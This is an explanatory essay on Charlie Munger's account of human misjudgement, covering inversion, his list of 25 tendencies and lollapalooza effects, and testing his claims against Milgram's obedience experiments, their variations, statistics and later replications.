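# Charlie Munger on misjudgement: inversion, checklists and lollapalooza effects

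## Inversion, the list of tendencies and lollapalooza effects

Charlie Munger (1924–2023) was an American lawyer and investor, best known as vice chairman of Berkshire Hathaway, the holding company that Warren Buffett built. In speeches over some twenty years, he set out a theory of why capable people make very large mistakes. He held that people have a couple of dozen automatic habits of mind, which he called tendencies, that are usually useful but sometimes mislead. He thought the worst errors come when several tendencies favour the same conclusion at once, and he called the extreme outcome a lollapalooza effect, after an old American slang word for something outstanding. His remedies were inversion, which means approaching a problem backward by asking what would cause failure, and a checklist of the tendencies.

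Munger ran no experiments and never took a course in psychology. He drew on a long business career and a habit of collecting other people's blunders. That experience is a reasonable source of hypotheses but does little to show which are true, so it matters exactly what he claimed. He was least exact about how tendencies combine, which was the point he cared about most.

### How the account grew

According to Michael Broggie's biographical chapter in *Poor Charlie's Almanack*, Peter Kaufman's edited collection of Munger's talks, Munger grew up in Omaha, studied mathematics for two years at the University of Michigan, trained as an army meteorologist and then got into Harvard Law School without a bachelor's degree. He graduated with high honours in 1948. He co-founded a Los Angeles law firm in 1962 and, according to the magazine Stanford Lawyer (2009), began working with Buffett in the mid-1960s.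 He died on 28 November 2023, five weeks before his hundredth birthday, according to Latticework Investing's *Charlie Munger* (2024).

Practising law led Munger to think about psychology. He started with a rough evolutionary picture of people as social animals who follow leaders and distrust outsiders, but found it too coarse to explain the extreme, recurring patterns of irrationality he met. So he built his own system from observation and general reading. The most useful help came late, from *Influence*, social psychologist Robert Cialdini's book for general readers about the techniques that get people to say yes. In *Charlie Munger on the Psychology of Human Misjudgment* (1995), the investor Whitney Tilson's transcript of a talk at Harvard, Munger said the book "filled in a lot of holes in my crude system". He sent copies to all his children and gave Cialdini a Class A share of Berkshire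 Hathaway as thanks. Athenarium's *Charlie Munger* lists Cialdini's six principles as reciprocation, commitment and consistency, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity. Each has a counterpart on Munger's list, though scarcity corresponds only loosely to deprival-superreaction, his name for an outsized reaction to losing something or nearly getting it.

Munger's list had about 20 principles when he spoke at the University of Southern California in April 1994, 24 at Harvard, and 25 tendencies in the final text of 2005. (Tilson guessed that the Harvard talk took place in June 1995, but Munger says in it that he is 70, which fits a talk he gave at the Harvard Faculty Club in October 1994.) The final text draws on the Harvard talk and two others, from 1992 and 1995. Munger rewrote it from memory at 81, in about 50 hours. Near the end he asks whether the talk contains errors of fact and reasoning,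 and answers "yes, almost surely yes".

That warning should be taken literally. In the Harvard talk, Munger retells an experiment in which Cialdini asked people on a campus to take juvenile delinquents to the zoo, and one in six agreed. Cialdini then asked other people for a much larger commitment and, when they refused, asked them to do the zoo trip instead. Half agreed. Within a few sentences, Munger describes this both as a rise from a third to a half and as a tripling, but only the tripling is consistent with one in six. The story's point still holds, but Munger uses numbers loosely, as a storyteller might, and gives few references to check them against. He says cheerfully that he stole the material from its discoverers and did not try to learn most of their names.

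### Collecting failures

Inversion is the earliest recorded part of Munger's account. On 13 June 1986 he gave the commencement speech at the Harvard School, a preparatory school in Los Angeles where he was a trustee and one of his sons was graduating. He told the boys how to be miserable rather than how to be happy. He took the idea from the television host Johnny Carson, who at an earlier graduation had recommended drugs, envy and resentment as routes to misery. Munger added four prescriptions: be unreliable, learn only from your own experience, stay down when life knocks you down, and ignore the countryman who wished he knew where he was going to die so that he could avoid going there.

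The countryman's joke illustrates Munger's method of inversion, which is to study how people get the opposite of the result you want and then avoid doing what they did. Munger credited the principle to the mathematician Carl Jacobi. By 2005 he described it as his ordinary practice, saying he had looked for good judgement mostly by collecting cases of bad judgement and thinking about how to avoid them.

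A decent argument for inversion is that failures repeat themselves. Munger's examples in 1986 were drunk driving, destructive cults and businesses that fail by making a predecessor's obvious mistake, and he remarked on how unoriginal such disasters are. If he was right, a fairly short list of things to avoid will cover many of the ways people fail.

A decade later he applied the same question to public policy. Anyone who wants to do good in a legislature, he told law students at Stanford in 1996, should begin by asking how to ruin a civilisation, and the answer is to pass laws that make cheating easy. His example was the Californian scheme for compensating workers for stress. The stress may well be real, he allowed, but almost nobody can separate honest claims from false ones, and once false claims pay, crooked lawyers and doctors organise themselves around them. Start from "how can the law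 help people who suffer stress at work?" and the scheme looks like an obvious kindness. Start from "how would somebody wreck this?" and its weak point turns up before anyone has voted. (Whether Munger weighed the honest claimants fairly is another matter. He thought it better that they get nothing.)

Munger used the word "inversion" loosely. In the 1986 speech he also counts Einstein as an inverter, for keeping Maxwell's laws of electromagnetism and revising Newton's laws of motion to fit them while almost everyone else tried the reverse. He counts Darwin too, for giving priority to evidence against his own theories. These are good habits, but neither involves listing the causes of failure in order to avoid them. That practice is the core of what Munger recommended, and it is also the one that somebody could teach to a group of people and test.

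Studying only failures doesn't show which traits set them apart from successes, though. If overoptimism turns up in forty ruined companies, it may have been just as common in forty that prospered.

### The 25 tendencies

Munger explained these habits by comparing people with ants. An ant gets by on a few fixed responses, one of which is to carry a dead nestmate out of the nest when it gives off a certain chemical. When the biologist E. O. Wilson painted the chemical on a live ant, the others dragged it out even though it was kicking. Such a response nearly always works, but it fails when circumstances or a person trigger it at the wrong moment. Munger thought the human brain takes similar shortcuts, despite having far more cells. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then moves both to a bucket of water at room temperature, the water feels cold to the first hand and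 hot to the second, because the nervous system registers contrast rather than temperature. He argued that thinking goes wrong in much the same way as perception.

Munger simply numbered his tendencies. The groups in this table are a convenience for the reader.

| Kind | Tendencies, with Munger's numbers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and losses | Reward- and punishment-superresponse (1), deprival-superreaction (14) | Doing and believing whatever pays; overreacting to a loss or a near miss |
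| Other people | Liking/loving (2), disliking/hating (3), Kantian fairness (7), envy/jealousy (8), reciprocation (9), social proof (15), authority-misinfluence (22) | Judging an idea by who holds it, how many hold it, or what one owes them |
| Protecting beliefs | Doubt-avoidance (4), inconsistency-avoidance (5), simple, pain-avoiding psychological denial (11), excessive self-regard (12), overoptimism (13) | Deciding too quickly and then refusing to reconsider |
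| Weighing evidence | Influence from mere association (10), contrast-misreaction (16), availability-misweighing (18) | Going by what is vivid, nearby or easy to recall |
| Inquiry and talk | Curiosity (6), twaddle (23), reason-respecting (24) | Accepting empty talk, or a meaningless reason, as if it were a good one |
| State of the brain | Stress-influence (17), use-it-or-lose-it (19), drug-misinfluence (20), senescence-misinfluence (21) | Judging worse under strain, out of practice, on drugs or in old age |
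| Combination | Lollapalooza (25) | Reaching an extreme when several of the others agree |

In Munger's list, social proof means taking what others do, or fail to do, as evidence of what is right. Authority-misinfluence is following a leader or expert who is wrong or whom one has misunderstood. Inconsistency-avoidance is the reluctance to change an existing belief, habit or commitment.

Munger put incentives first because he thought everyone, himself included, underrates them. His favourite case was Federal Express, which had to move all its packages between aircraft at a single airport every night and could not get the night shift to finish on time. Appeals to duty failed. The problem went away when the company switched from paying by the hour to paying by the shift and let people go home once the planes were loaded. In a more disturbing example, income shaped a man's beliefs as well as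 his behaviour. For years, a surgeon in Lincoln, Nebraska, sent normal gall bladders to the hospital's pathology laboratory by the basketful. Munger asked one of the doctors who finally removed him whether the surgeon had known he was committing fraud. The doctor said he had not, and that he sincerely believed the gall bladder was the source of all disease. Munger thought most of the tendencies work below awareness in this way, so good intentions offer little protection against them.

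Munger's list mixes different kinds of things. Curiosity and respect for reasons are usually virtues, and old age is hardly a habit of mind. Munger conceded that the tendencies overlap and that someone else could divide them differently. The 25th, the lollapalooza tendency, is the oddest entry because it is a claim about what happens when the other 24 combine.

### Using the list

Munger described his own routine as a two-track analysis. He first asked what the real interests and probabilities were, the way a bridge player works out a hand. Then he asked which subconscious influences might be affecting the people involved, including himself. The list belongs to the second track. He wanted people to go through every item every time, as a pilot does with a pre-flight checklist, because people tend to stop looking once they have found one cause that fits. He accused psychologists of doing this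 with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, where they saw the influence of authority and for years missed the other causes.

A story Munger told at Stanford suggests how this might work in practice. Two sets of engineers had each recommended a course of action that happened to be very profitable for them. Munger was no engineer, but the bias was so plain that he distrusted both. He found a third engineer and took his advice, which one of the earlier engineers later admitted was better. The list helped Munger see whose confidence to discount, but he still needed someone who knew the engineering to work out what to build.

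A Stanford student asked Munger how anyone could tell which principles are right, and whether twenty of them, all interacting, would produce too much crosstalk to be useful. Munger replied that the principles are obvious once stated, for example that people copy other people, and that the world is complicated and one must put up with it. This answers only part of the question. Even if social proof obviously exists, it may not be obvious how strong it is in a given case or how it interacts with an incentive. The list can also mislead when applied to past events, because a patient reader can find five or six of its 25 items in almost any disaster, and probably in most successes as well.

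Munger thought the tendencies did much more good than harm, since otherwise evolution would not have left them in place, and he thought people could not remove them anyway. He proposed instead to arrange matters so that a tendency does less harm, and called such arrangements antidotes. Many of his examples are rules for institutions and have little to do with individual willpower. Johnson & Johnson made its managers go back to old acquisitions and compare their predictions with the results, while most companies let the records disappear. The delegates who wrote the United States Constitution met in secret, kept no record of votes by name until the final vote, allowed themselves to reverse any vote before the end, and then voted once on the whole document. These rules made it easier for delegates to change their minds, because they had taken no public position that they would feel bound to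 stick to.

Munger also thought that knowledge alone helps. He said that the more people learn about the system, the less true it becomes, because people who recognise a tendency can resist it. He called this fairly optimistic prediction a paradox, but it didn't trouble him.

### What "combine" could mean

Munger's main complaint about academic psychology was that it treated tendencies one at a time. He had skimmed three introductory textbooks in about 1990 and found that the writers collected experiments as a boy collects butterflies, with little interest in how they fitted together. He said that tendencies in life are numerous and intertwined, and that the writers mostly declined to work out their joint effects. He suspected the professors of wanting to build a whole science out of one kind of tidy laboratory experiment, as if physicists had given up astrophysics because stars do not fit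 in a laboratory. By his own account he had read almost no psychology since, so his complaint is about the textbooks of that period. It is also a little unfair, because researchers must measure two influences separately before they can say that the two have a larger effect together.

A confluence is several tendencies acting at the same time in the same direction, whatever the result. A lollapalooza effect is an extreme outcome that a confluence produces. Captain Cook's sauerkraut, a story Munger loved, is a good example of a small confluence. Cook wanted his crew to eat sauerkraut because Dutch ships carried it and had less scurvy, but he knew English sailors would refuse it. For a long time he served it only to the officers, in full view of the men, and then he let the men have it one day a week. Eventually the whole crew was eating it. In the terms of Munger's list, the officers supplied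 authority and social proof, and the rationing probably made the dish seem worth having.

The distinction guards against a circular argument. If people only notice confluences when the result is spectacular, then confluences will seem to always have spectacular results. Munger was more careful in 1996 than many of his readers have been. He said that when four or five forces come together, "you often get lollapalooza effects". To know how often, one also has to count the confluences that had no spectacular result.

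When several tendencies act together, their joint effect could be additive (equal to the sum of their separate effects) or super-additive (larger than that sum). There could also be a threshold, so that behaviour barely changes as pressure builds and then flips at some point.

These models have different practical implications. If effects simply add, removing any one pressure does a fixed amount of good, whatever other pressures are present. If they are super-additive, removing one pressure also stops it from strengthening the others, so even a modest antidote may help a lot. If there is a threshold, removing one pressure may solve the problem completely or change nothing, depending on how far the combined pressure exceeds the threshold.

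In the final talk, Munger never settled whether combined tendencies merely add together or produce more than their sum. He defines the lollapalooza tendency as getting "extreme consequences" from a confluence of tendencies, but "extreme" describes only the size of the result. Three strong pressures could produce an extreme result just by adding together.

Writers who summarise Munger tend to make bolder claims than he does. *Lollapalooza Effect*, an anonymous set of notes, defines the idea as an "explosive, nonlinear outcome". *Lollapalooza Effects*, also anonymous notes, describes something close to critical mass in physics, where little happens until a threshold is reached and then the result is sudden. *Confluence of tendencies produces extreme outcomes* attributes to the final talk the view that the result is "not additive but explosive", though Munger doesn't go that far there when he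 discusses how tendencies combine.

The physics does have some basis in Munger. In his 1994 talk at the University of Southern California he names critical mass and the engineer's idea of a breakpoint as powerful models, but he is listing useful ideas from the hard sciences and has not yet reached psychology. Another passage in the *Almanack* does tie critical mass to the lollapalooza, but it comes from an editorial chapter about Munger's virtues as an investor. *Lollapalooza Effect* also quotes him, with some words cut, as saying that several forces acting together produce a nuclear explosion. He may well have said this at Stanford in 1996. Kaufman abridged that talk for the book, and in the printed version Munger refers to an earlier explanation of the lollapalooza effect that is not there. So he probably accepted the threshold picture for some cases, but he does not commit himself to it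 in his last and most considered text.

He also told at least one story that seems to describe a threshold, though he didn't call it that. A friend's factory in Texas had so many fraudulent injury claims that insurance premiums passed a tenth of the payroll. Workers were first drawn by the money, but each one who claimed made claiming look more normal to the next, until the union could not have stopped it even if it had tried. The friend moved the work to Utah, where the cost fell to 2% of payroll. A small difference at the start can grow into a very large one when each person's conduct becomes social proof for somebody else. The two workforces also differed in other ways, and Munger himself attributed the result to the Utah workers being Mormons, so the story illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence for it.

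### A worked example

Even deciding whether effects are additive or super-additive is harder than it looks. Suppose 5% of people agree to a request without any pressure, 15% agree when only an authority figure is added, and 15% agree when they only see others agreeing. It isn't obvious what percentage should agree under both pressures if the effects merely add.

The obvious answer is 25%, because each pressure added 10 percentage points to the starting rate of 5%. If the experimenter finds 37%, the two pressures together seem to have had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

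Adding percentages can give impossible results, however, because they stop at 100. If 40% of people complied at the start and 75% under either pressure alone, the same sum would predict that 110% comply under both. Statisticians therefore often work with odds, which here are the number of people who comply divided by the number who do not. At 5%, the odds are 5 divided by 95, or about 0.053. At 15%, they are 15 divided by 85, or about 0.176, so each pressure multiplies the odds by roughly 3.35. Multiplying the starting odds by that figure twice gives about 0.59, meaning that 59 people comply for every 100 who do not. That is 59 out of 159, or 37%.

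The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each pressure adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, in this case 1.21. Together, the two pressures raise the log-odds from −2.94 to −0.52, which converts back to the same 37%. The combined effect is therefore exactly additive in log-odds, although it is super-additive in percentage points.

Two more rules are just as easy to defend. One treats each pressure as a separate chance to win over people who would otherwise hold out, and the other has each pressure multiply the compliance rate.

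| What "merely adding" means | Calculation | Prediction under both pressures |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chances to persuade | Each pressure leaves 85/95 of the holdouts unmoved | 24% |
| Adding percentage points | 5 + 10 + 10 | 25% |
| Adding log-odds | Starting odds × 3.35 × 3.35 | 37% |
| Multiplying rates | 5% × 3 × 3 | 45% |

So a finding of 37% can honestly be reported as more than additive, exactly additive or less than additive, depending on the rule. Under all four rules, a finding above 45% is more than additive and one below 24% is less than additive. In between, a claim of super-additivity means little until the person making it says which scale it is on, preferably before seeing the data. The best scale depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how many extra people will be harmed should use percentage points, because they correspond to numbers of people.

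The threshold picture has the same problem. It assumes that each person switches from refusal to compliance when the total pressure passes their breaking point. If the pressures simply add, and breaking points vary between people according to a suitable logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the group's figures come out at 5%, 15%, 15% and 37%. These percentages look super-additive even though the pressures are additive and every individual has a sharp threshold.

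A real test would need at least a factorial experiment, which tests each influence alone, all of them together and none of them. With two pressures, that makes four groups. The experimenter has to assign people to the groups at random and make the same request of all of them, or differences between the groups may come from something else. The groups also need to be large. In the example, the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 12 percentage points. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on that excess is about 14 points either way, so the experimenter could not rule out an excess of zero. With 400 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 7 points. To find a threshold, the experimenter would also have to test each pressure at several strengths, to see whether the effect jumps at some point.

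The number of groups an experiment needs doubles with each tendency added. Six tendencies, each present or absent, need 64 groups, and all 24 of Munger's basic tendencies would need nearly 17 million. An experimenter can use fewer groups by assuming that the more complicated interactions are too small to matter, but Munger rejected that assumption. The number of groups needed seems a likelier reason for studying tendencies one or two at a time than envy of physics, which was one of Munger's guesses. A historical disaster provides data for only one of those groups, usually the one in which every tendency was present.

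## Milgram's obedience experiments

In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a social psychologist at Yale University, found that most of the ordinary men he recruited would give a stranger what looked like dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Munger thought this was a lollapalooza effect. In the final text of his talk, in Stripe Press's edition of the *Almanack*, he says that "about six powerful psychological tendencies" acted together to produce it, and that almost any intelligent person going down his checklist would have seen this. He says psychologists needed more than a thousand papers to get nearly as far.

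Milgram's experiments test Munger's ideas better than a historical disaster can, because Milgram varied the conditions. He ran 23 versions between August 1961 and May 1962, and his records show what happened when some of the pressures were missing.

### The procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version of the experiment. Milgram advertised for men aged 20 to 50 to take part in a study of memory and learning. He paid them $4.50 and told them the money was theirs for turning up, whatever happened afterwards. Each man met an experimenter in a grey technician's coat, played by a biology teacher, and a second volunteer, a mild-mannered accountant who was working for Milgram. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would teach and who would learn. Both slips said "Teacher", so the accountant always became the learner.

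In the next room, the experimenter strapped the learner into a chair and attached an electrode to his wrist. The experimenter said the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage. The teacher then received a sample shock of 45 volts. The generator in front of him had 30 switches, rising from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX".

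The teacher read out a list of word pairs and then tested the learner on them. For each wrong answer he had to announce the voltage, give the shock and go one switch higher next time. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers to every right one, and received no shocks. If the teacher balked, the experimenter used four prods in a fixed order, from "Please continue" up to "You have no other choice, you must go on". A man who still refused after the fourth could stop. Milgram counted a man as obedient only if he reached 450 volts.

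In this version the learner did not protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315 volts and then went silent, and the experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. Of the 40 men, none stopped before 300 volts, 14 stopped between 300 and 375 volts, and 26 went to the end. Many of the men sweated, trembled, groaned or dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter, one so convulsive that Milgram had to halt the session.

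In the second version, the usual baseline, the teacher could hear the learner cry out through the wall. Twenty-five of 40 men still went to 450 volts. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram recalled that psychiatrists had expected about one person in a thousand to do so. Fourteen Yale psychology students he asked about the procedure beforehand guessed 1.2% on average.

### Which six tendencies?

Munger never lists all six tendencies. In the final talk he names social proof and authority-misinfluence, and he tells the story under the second heading. In the earlier Harvard talk he named three others, though he counted only four tendencies in all. One of the three was the effect of giving a reason, since the experimenter gave a false reason for the shocks. The other two were commitment and contrast. Munger thought both played a part because the voltage rose in tiny steps, so each shock followed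 from the one before and barely differed from it.

That makes five. The last two rows of the table are a reconstruction, with two candidates for the sixth.

| Tendency | Feature of the experiment | Who names it | In Milgram's 1963 list of causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority-misinfluence | A stern experimenter giving orders at Yale | Munger, final talk | Yes |
| Social proof | "Inactive bystanders" | Munger, final talk | No |
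| Reason-respecting | The shocks serve science | Munger, Harvard talk | Yes |
| Inconsistency-avoidance | The teacher has agreed to help and has already given smaller shocks | Munger, Harvard talk | Partly: the promise to help, but not the earlier shocks |
| Contrast-misreaction | Steps of only 15 volts | Munger, Harvard talk | No |
| Reciprocation | Payment in advance | Reconstruction | Yes |
| Stress-influence | A sudden conflict with little time to think | Reconstruction | Yes |

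The last column is awkward for Munger, who complained that psychologists had for years seen only authority at work. Milgram's first paper on the subject ends by listing 13 features of the situation that might help explain the result, including Yale's reputation, the worthy purpose, the volunteer's sense of commitment, the payment, the fair-looking draw and the lack of time for reflection. Milgram wrote that further experiments could test many of these suggestions. He had already tested payment, and found that 43 unpaid Yale undergraduates behaved much like the paid men. That counts against payment as an important cause, and so against reciprocation as the sixth tendency.

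Munger has a point about the small steps, which are missing from Milgram's list, but he wasn't the first to make it. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) credits the idea to a 1981 paper by S. J. Gilbert, published well before the Harvard talk. The idea is plausible, but none of Milgram's 23 versions tested it by changing the size of the steps.

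Munger is wrong about bystanders in the standard experiment. He says the man at the switches took the silence of inactive bystanders as a sign that his behaviour was acceptable. Milgram describes each session as having one real participant (the "teacher"), the experimenter and an accomplice, who was strapped to a chair in another room. Some observers watched through one-way mirrors, but the teacher couldn't see them. Some later versions seated other apparent volunteers beside the teacher, but Milgram had them rebel, urge the teacher on or work the switches, and never tested the effect of their silence.

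Munger may have carried over the idea of social proof through inaction from the murder of Kitty Genovese. In the same talk, he uses that case to show that people can see others' inaction as proof that inaction is right. He had been more careful about the case at Harvard, where he said social proof was only part of the explanation. Whatever the truth about Genovese, Milgram's experiments provide no evidence about social proof through inaction.

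### Changing one thing at a time

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) has the fullest set of figures, based on Milgram's handwritten data sheets in the Yale archive. The table gives the obedience rate and its log-odds for the baseline and several variations. A shift of 0.7 in the log-odds roughly doubles or halves the odds.

| Version | Obeyed | Rate | Log-odds | Shift from baseline |
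|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: learner audible through the wall | 25 of 40 | 62.5% | 0.51 | – |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% | −0.41 | −0.92 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% | −0.85 | −1.36 |
| Experimenter absent | 9 of 40 | 22.5% | −1.24 | −1.75 |
| Ordinary man suggests the shock levels | 4 of 20 | 20% | −1.39 | −1.90 |
| Ordinary man whom the experimenter has put in charge | 11 of 20 | 55% | 0.20 | −0.31 |
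| Two peers rebel | 4 of 40 | 10% | −2.20 | −2.71 |
| Two peers obey and urge the teacher on | 29 of 40 | 72.5% | 0.97 | +0.46 |
| A peer gives the shocks while the participant reads the words | 37 of 40 | 92.5% | 2.51 | +2.00 |
| Teacher chooses the shock levels | 1 of 40 | 2.5% | −3.66 | −4.17 |

These results support authority as an explanation. The largest shift in the table came from removing the order to increase the shocks. One man in 40 then went to 450 volts, though the Yale setting, the scientific purpose, the payment and the lottery for roles stayed the same. In another version, the experimenter told the teacher to stop while the learner insisted on continuing, and all 20 teachers stopped. So the men weren't using the experiment as an excuse to hurt somebody, and they followed the experimenter rather than whoever was most insistent.

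It is less clear what made the experimenter an authority. In one version, he left the shock levels to the participants' discretion, and 20% followed an ordinary man's suggestions. Writers often quote this rate to show that people obey only a legitimate authority. But when the experimenter explicitly gave the ordinary man the decision before leaving, 11 of 20 men obeyed him, not far below the baseline. Obedience may depend less on a grey coat than on a clear instruction from someone who seems entitled to give it.

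Munger called social proof a "very important force" and would presumably have expected obedient peers to increase obedience a lot. According to the Dublin Review of Books, Milgram expected this too. He had studied conformity under Solomon Asch, who showed that people often go along with a group's obviously wrong answers, and he first conceived the obedience experiments as a further study of peer pressure. He planned to compare people acting alone with people in groups full of confederates eager to give shocks. In the experiments, 62.5% of lone participants obeyed, and adding two obedient peers raised the rate by only 10 percentage points.

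With 40 men in each version, the margin of error on the difference made by obedient peers is about 20 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or quite large. When Milgram kept the script the same and changed only the actors playing the experimenter and the learner, the obedience rate fell from 65% to 50%. That is a shift of 0.62 in log-odds, more than the obedient peers produced. Obedience had not reached a ceiling, because it rose to 92.5% when a peer worked the switches.

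Rebellious peers had a far larger effect, dividing the odds of obedience by 15. One possible reason is that an obedient peer tells the teacher nothing he hasn't already heard from the experimenter, while a rebel shows him that he can refuse and that very little happens if he does. Rebels also confront the experimenter first, so the teacher doesn't have to. Grzyb and Dolinski describe an account in which many people continued because they dreaded a face-to-face confrontation with the experimenter. In versions where the teacher could stop without starting one, an average of 11% went to the end, compared with 55% when he could not. On this account, social proof in Milgram's laboratory mostly helped people stop, which makes it more useful to Munger as an antidote than as one of his six causes.

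### Adding or multiplying

Milgram's variations show that many features of the situation affected obedience, but he usually removed only one feature at a time, so they cannot show that their effects multiply.

Suppose 60% of people obey under two pressures and 20% obey when the experimenter removes either one. Testing whether the pressures strengthen each other also requires a group under neither pressure. If 4% of that group obey, the pressures add in log-odds, each multiplying the odds of obeying by six. If 20% obey, each pressure has an effect only when combined with the other.

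The synthesis by Haslam and colleagues doesn't avoid this problem. They pooled 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% obeyed. They left out two versions in which obeying meant not going to 450 volts. They described each version by 14 features, such as whether the experimenter was present and whether the learner was a friend, then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature shifts the log-odds of obedience when the others stay the same.

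Eight features made a reliable difference to obedience. It was higher when the experimenter gave explicit orders and when somebody else delivered the shock. It was lower when two experimenters contradicted each other, when the experimenter was away, when peers rebelled, when the learner was closer and when he was the teacher's friend or relative. Oddly, obedience was also higher when the authority was only a peer, but the researchers suspected that this was an artefact of overlap between the features. The effect of pressure from obedient peers, an estimated shift of 0.78, narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The prestige of the setting made no detectable difference. In a dingy office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, 47.5% of men obeyed, close to the lower of the two rates for the same script at Yale.

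But the regression assumes, without testing, that each feature shifts the log-odds of obedience by a fixed amount and that these shifts add together. The finding that "Eight factors influenced obedience" is therefore good evidence that several things were at work, but no evidence that their combined effect was greater than the sum of their separate effects.

Four of Milgram's versions happen to form something close to a factorial experiment on two of Munger's tendencies. In two versions the experimenter ordered each increase in shock level, and in the other two the participant chose the level. One version in each pair had the participant alone, and the other added two peers who pushed towards higher shocks.

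| | Participant alone | Two peers push upwards |
|---|---|---|
| No orders to increase | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Orders to increase | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The peers added 15 percentage points without orders but only 10 with them, or 2.11 and 0.46 in log-odds. If the effects of the two pressures simply added, 77.5% of men would have obeyed under both on the percentage-point scale, and 93% on the log-odds scale. In fact 72.5% did. That is slightly more than the 68% expected if the peers had an independent chance of persuading each man who would have resisted orders alone. The combined effect does not look explosive, and orders and peers seem, if anything, to be partial substitutes.

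This evidence is only suggestive. The bottom-left and top-left figures differ enormously, but one of them is based on a single obedient man, and the margin of error on the interaction is about 24 points. The two versions with peers also differed in more than the orders. When the group chose the shock level, the lowest of three bids set it, so the participant could keep the shocks low by himself.

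Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) describes a much later experiment with a proper factorial design. Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb randomly assigned 160 people to four groups, varying whether the experimenter was in the participant's room and whether the learner was. They stopped every session at 150 volts for ethical reasons. With the experimenter in the room, 69 of 80 people obeyed every instruction, compared with 59 of 80 when he was elsewhere. With the learner in the room, 57 of 80 did, compared with 70 of 80 when he was elsewhere. Both differences are in the direction Milgram's results would suggest. Testing whether the two effects multiply would require the count for each of the four groups, which can't be calculated from these totals.

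Munger's definition of a confluence counts the tendencies that favour an outcome but leaves out those that oppose it. Milgram's teachers were also under pressure to stop, from a man asking for mercy. Haslam and colleagues found that features on the learner's side influenced obedience nearly as much as features on the experimenter's side. Only 3 of 20 men went to 450 volts when the learner was a friend or relative. The high baseline rate therefore depended partly on the pressure to stop being weak, because the learner was a stranger behind a wall.

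Milgram used trial and error in pilot sessions to arrive at a baseline procedure with a high obedience rate, according to *The Psychologist*'s summary of the researcher N. Russell's history of the project. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of social psychology's gloomy account of human nature, makes the same point and argues that Milgram and later writers overinterpreted the result. Munger thought that successful cults stumble on their combination of pressures through practice, and Milgram seems to have found his in a similar way. But because Milgram tuned the procedure to produce an extreme outcome, the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary combinations of pressures produce one.

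### Repeating it, and believing it

Researchers can no longer run the full procedure. Most recent work uses a short version that Jerry Burger introduced in a 2009 replication, which ends the session after the tenth switch, at 150 volts. Dolinski, Grzyb and colleagues used it in a replication published in 2017. In some of these studies, participants and confederates filled in questionnaires together beforehand and sometimes chatted. According to Grzyb and Dolinski, this made no difference to obedience.

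In a 2025 experiment, Grzyb and Dolinski asked whether people would obey less if they had really taught the learner before testing him. In the standard role, 36 of 40 participants reached 150 volts, compared with 31 of the 40 who had first spent about eight minutes teaching. That difference could easily be chance, but the experimenter had to prod those who had taught first more often, by a statistically significant margin. The researchers had also told all participants at least three times that they could leave and keep the money.

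These studies make it hard to dismiss Milgram's finding as specific to 1961, but they don't show that people today would go to 450 volts as often as they did then. In Milgram's first version, all 40 men went past 150 volts and 14 of them later refused, so the short procedure would have counted all 40 as obedient.

A more serious doubt is whether the original participants believed the shocks were real. Milgram reported that with few exceptions they did. When asked afterwards how painful the last shocks had been, they rated them 13.42 on average on a 14-point scale. Jarrett (2017) reported a contrary reading of the evidence in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous*. Gina Perry, who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*, found in a later analysis that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely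 to defy the experimenter, according to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019).

If that is right, the baseline rate overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger, because doubters make up a disproportionate share of the obedient. Some of them may have claimed to doubt only afterwards, as an excuse, and the men who trembled were probably not sure it was a hoax. But the problem also affects the variations. Haslam and colleagues note that, by Milgram's own account, participants found some versions hard to take seriously, and the regression by Haslam and colleagues had no measure of belief. Some of the apparent effect of a pressure could therefore come from how convincing the performance was.

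Perry also stresses, correctly, that most of Milgram's participants across all versions of the experiment defied the experimenter. But the overall rate doesn't mean much, because Milgram chose how many versions to run with rebels, absent experimenters or learners in the same room, and a different selection would have given a different majority.

### Following a cause

Milgram argued that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible. Munger's authority-misinfluence is close to this idea. The main rival explanation is engaged followership, in which people cooperate with a cause they accept (science, in Milgram's laboratory). Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that tyranny may come from identifying with authorities who present vicious acts as virtuous,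 rather than from blind conformity.

The account has an advantage over theories that explain only why people obey, because a good explanation must also cover when they didn't, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts* points out. Supporters of the account asked social psychologists and students to judge, for 15 of Milgram's versions, how far a participant would identify with the experimenter and how far with the learner. Obedience was higher in versions where the judges expected more identification with the experimenter. The account also fits how participants responded to the experimenter's prods. The first three, which are closer to requests, generally worked, while the fourth, the only plain command, always ended in refusal. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* adds that many participants were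 proud to have contributed to the research. *Shock Treatment*, which restaged Milgram's work using digital realism, draws on historians' evidence that Adolf Eichmann, long seen as the model of the unthinking official, pursued his victims with initiative and zeal.

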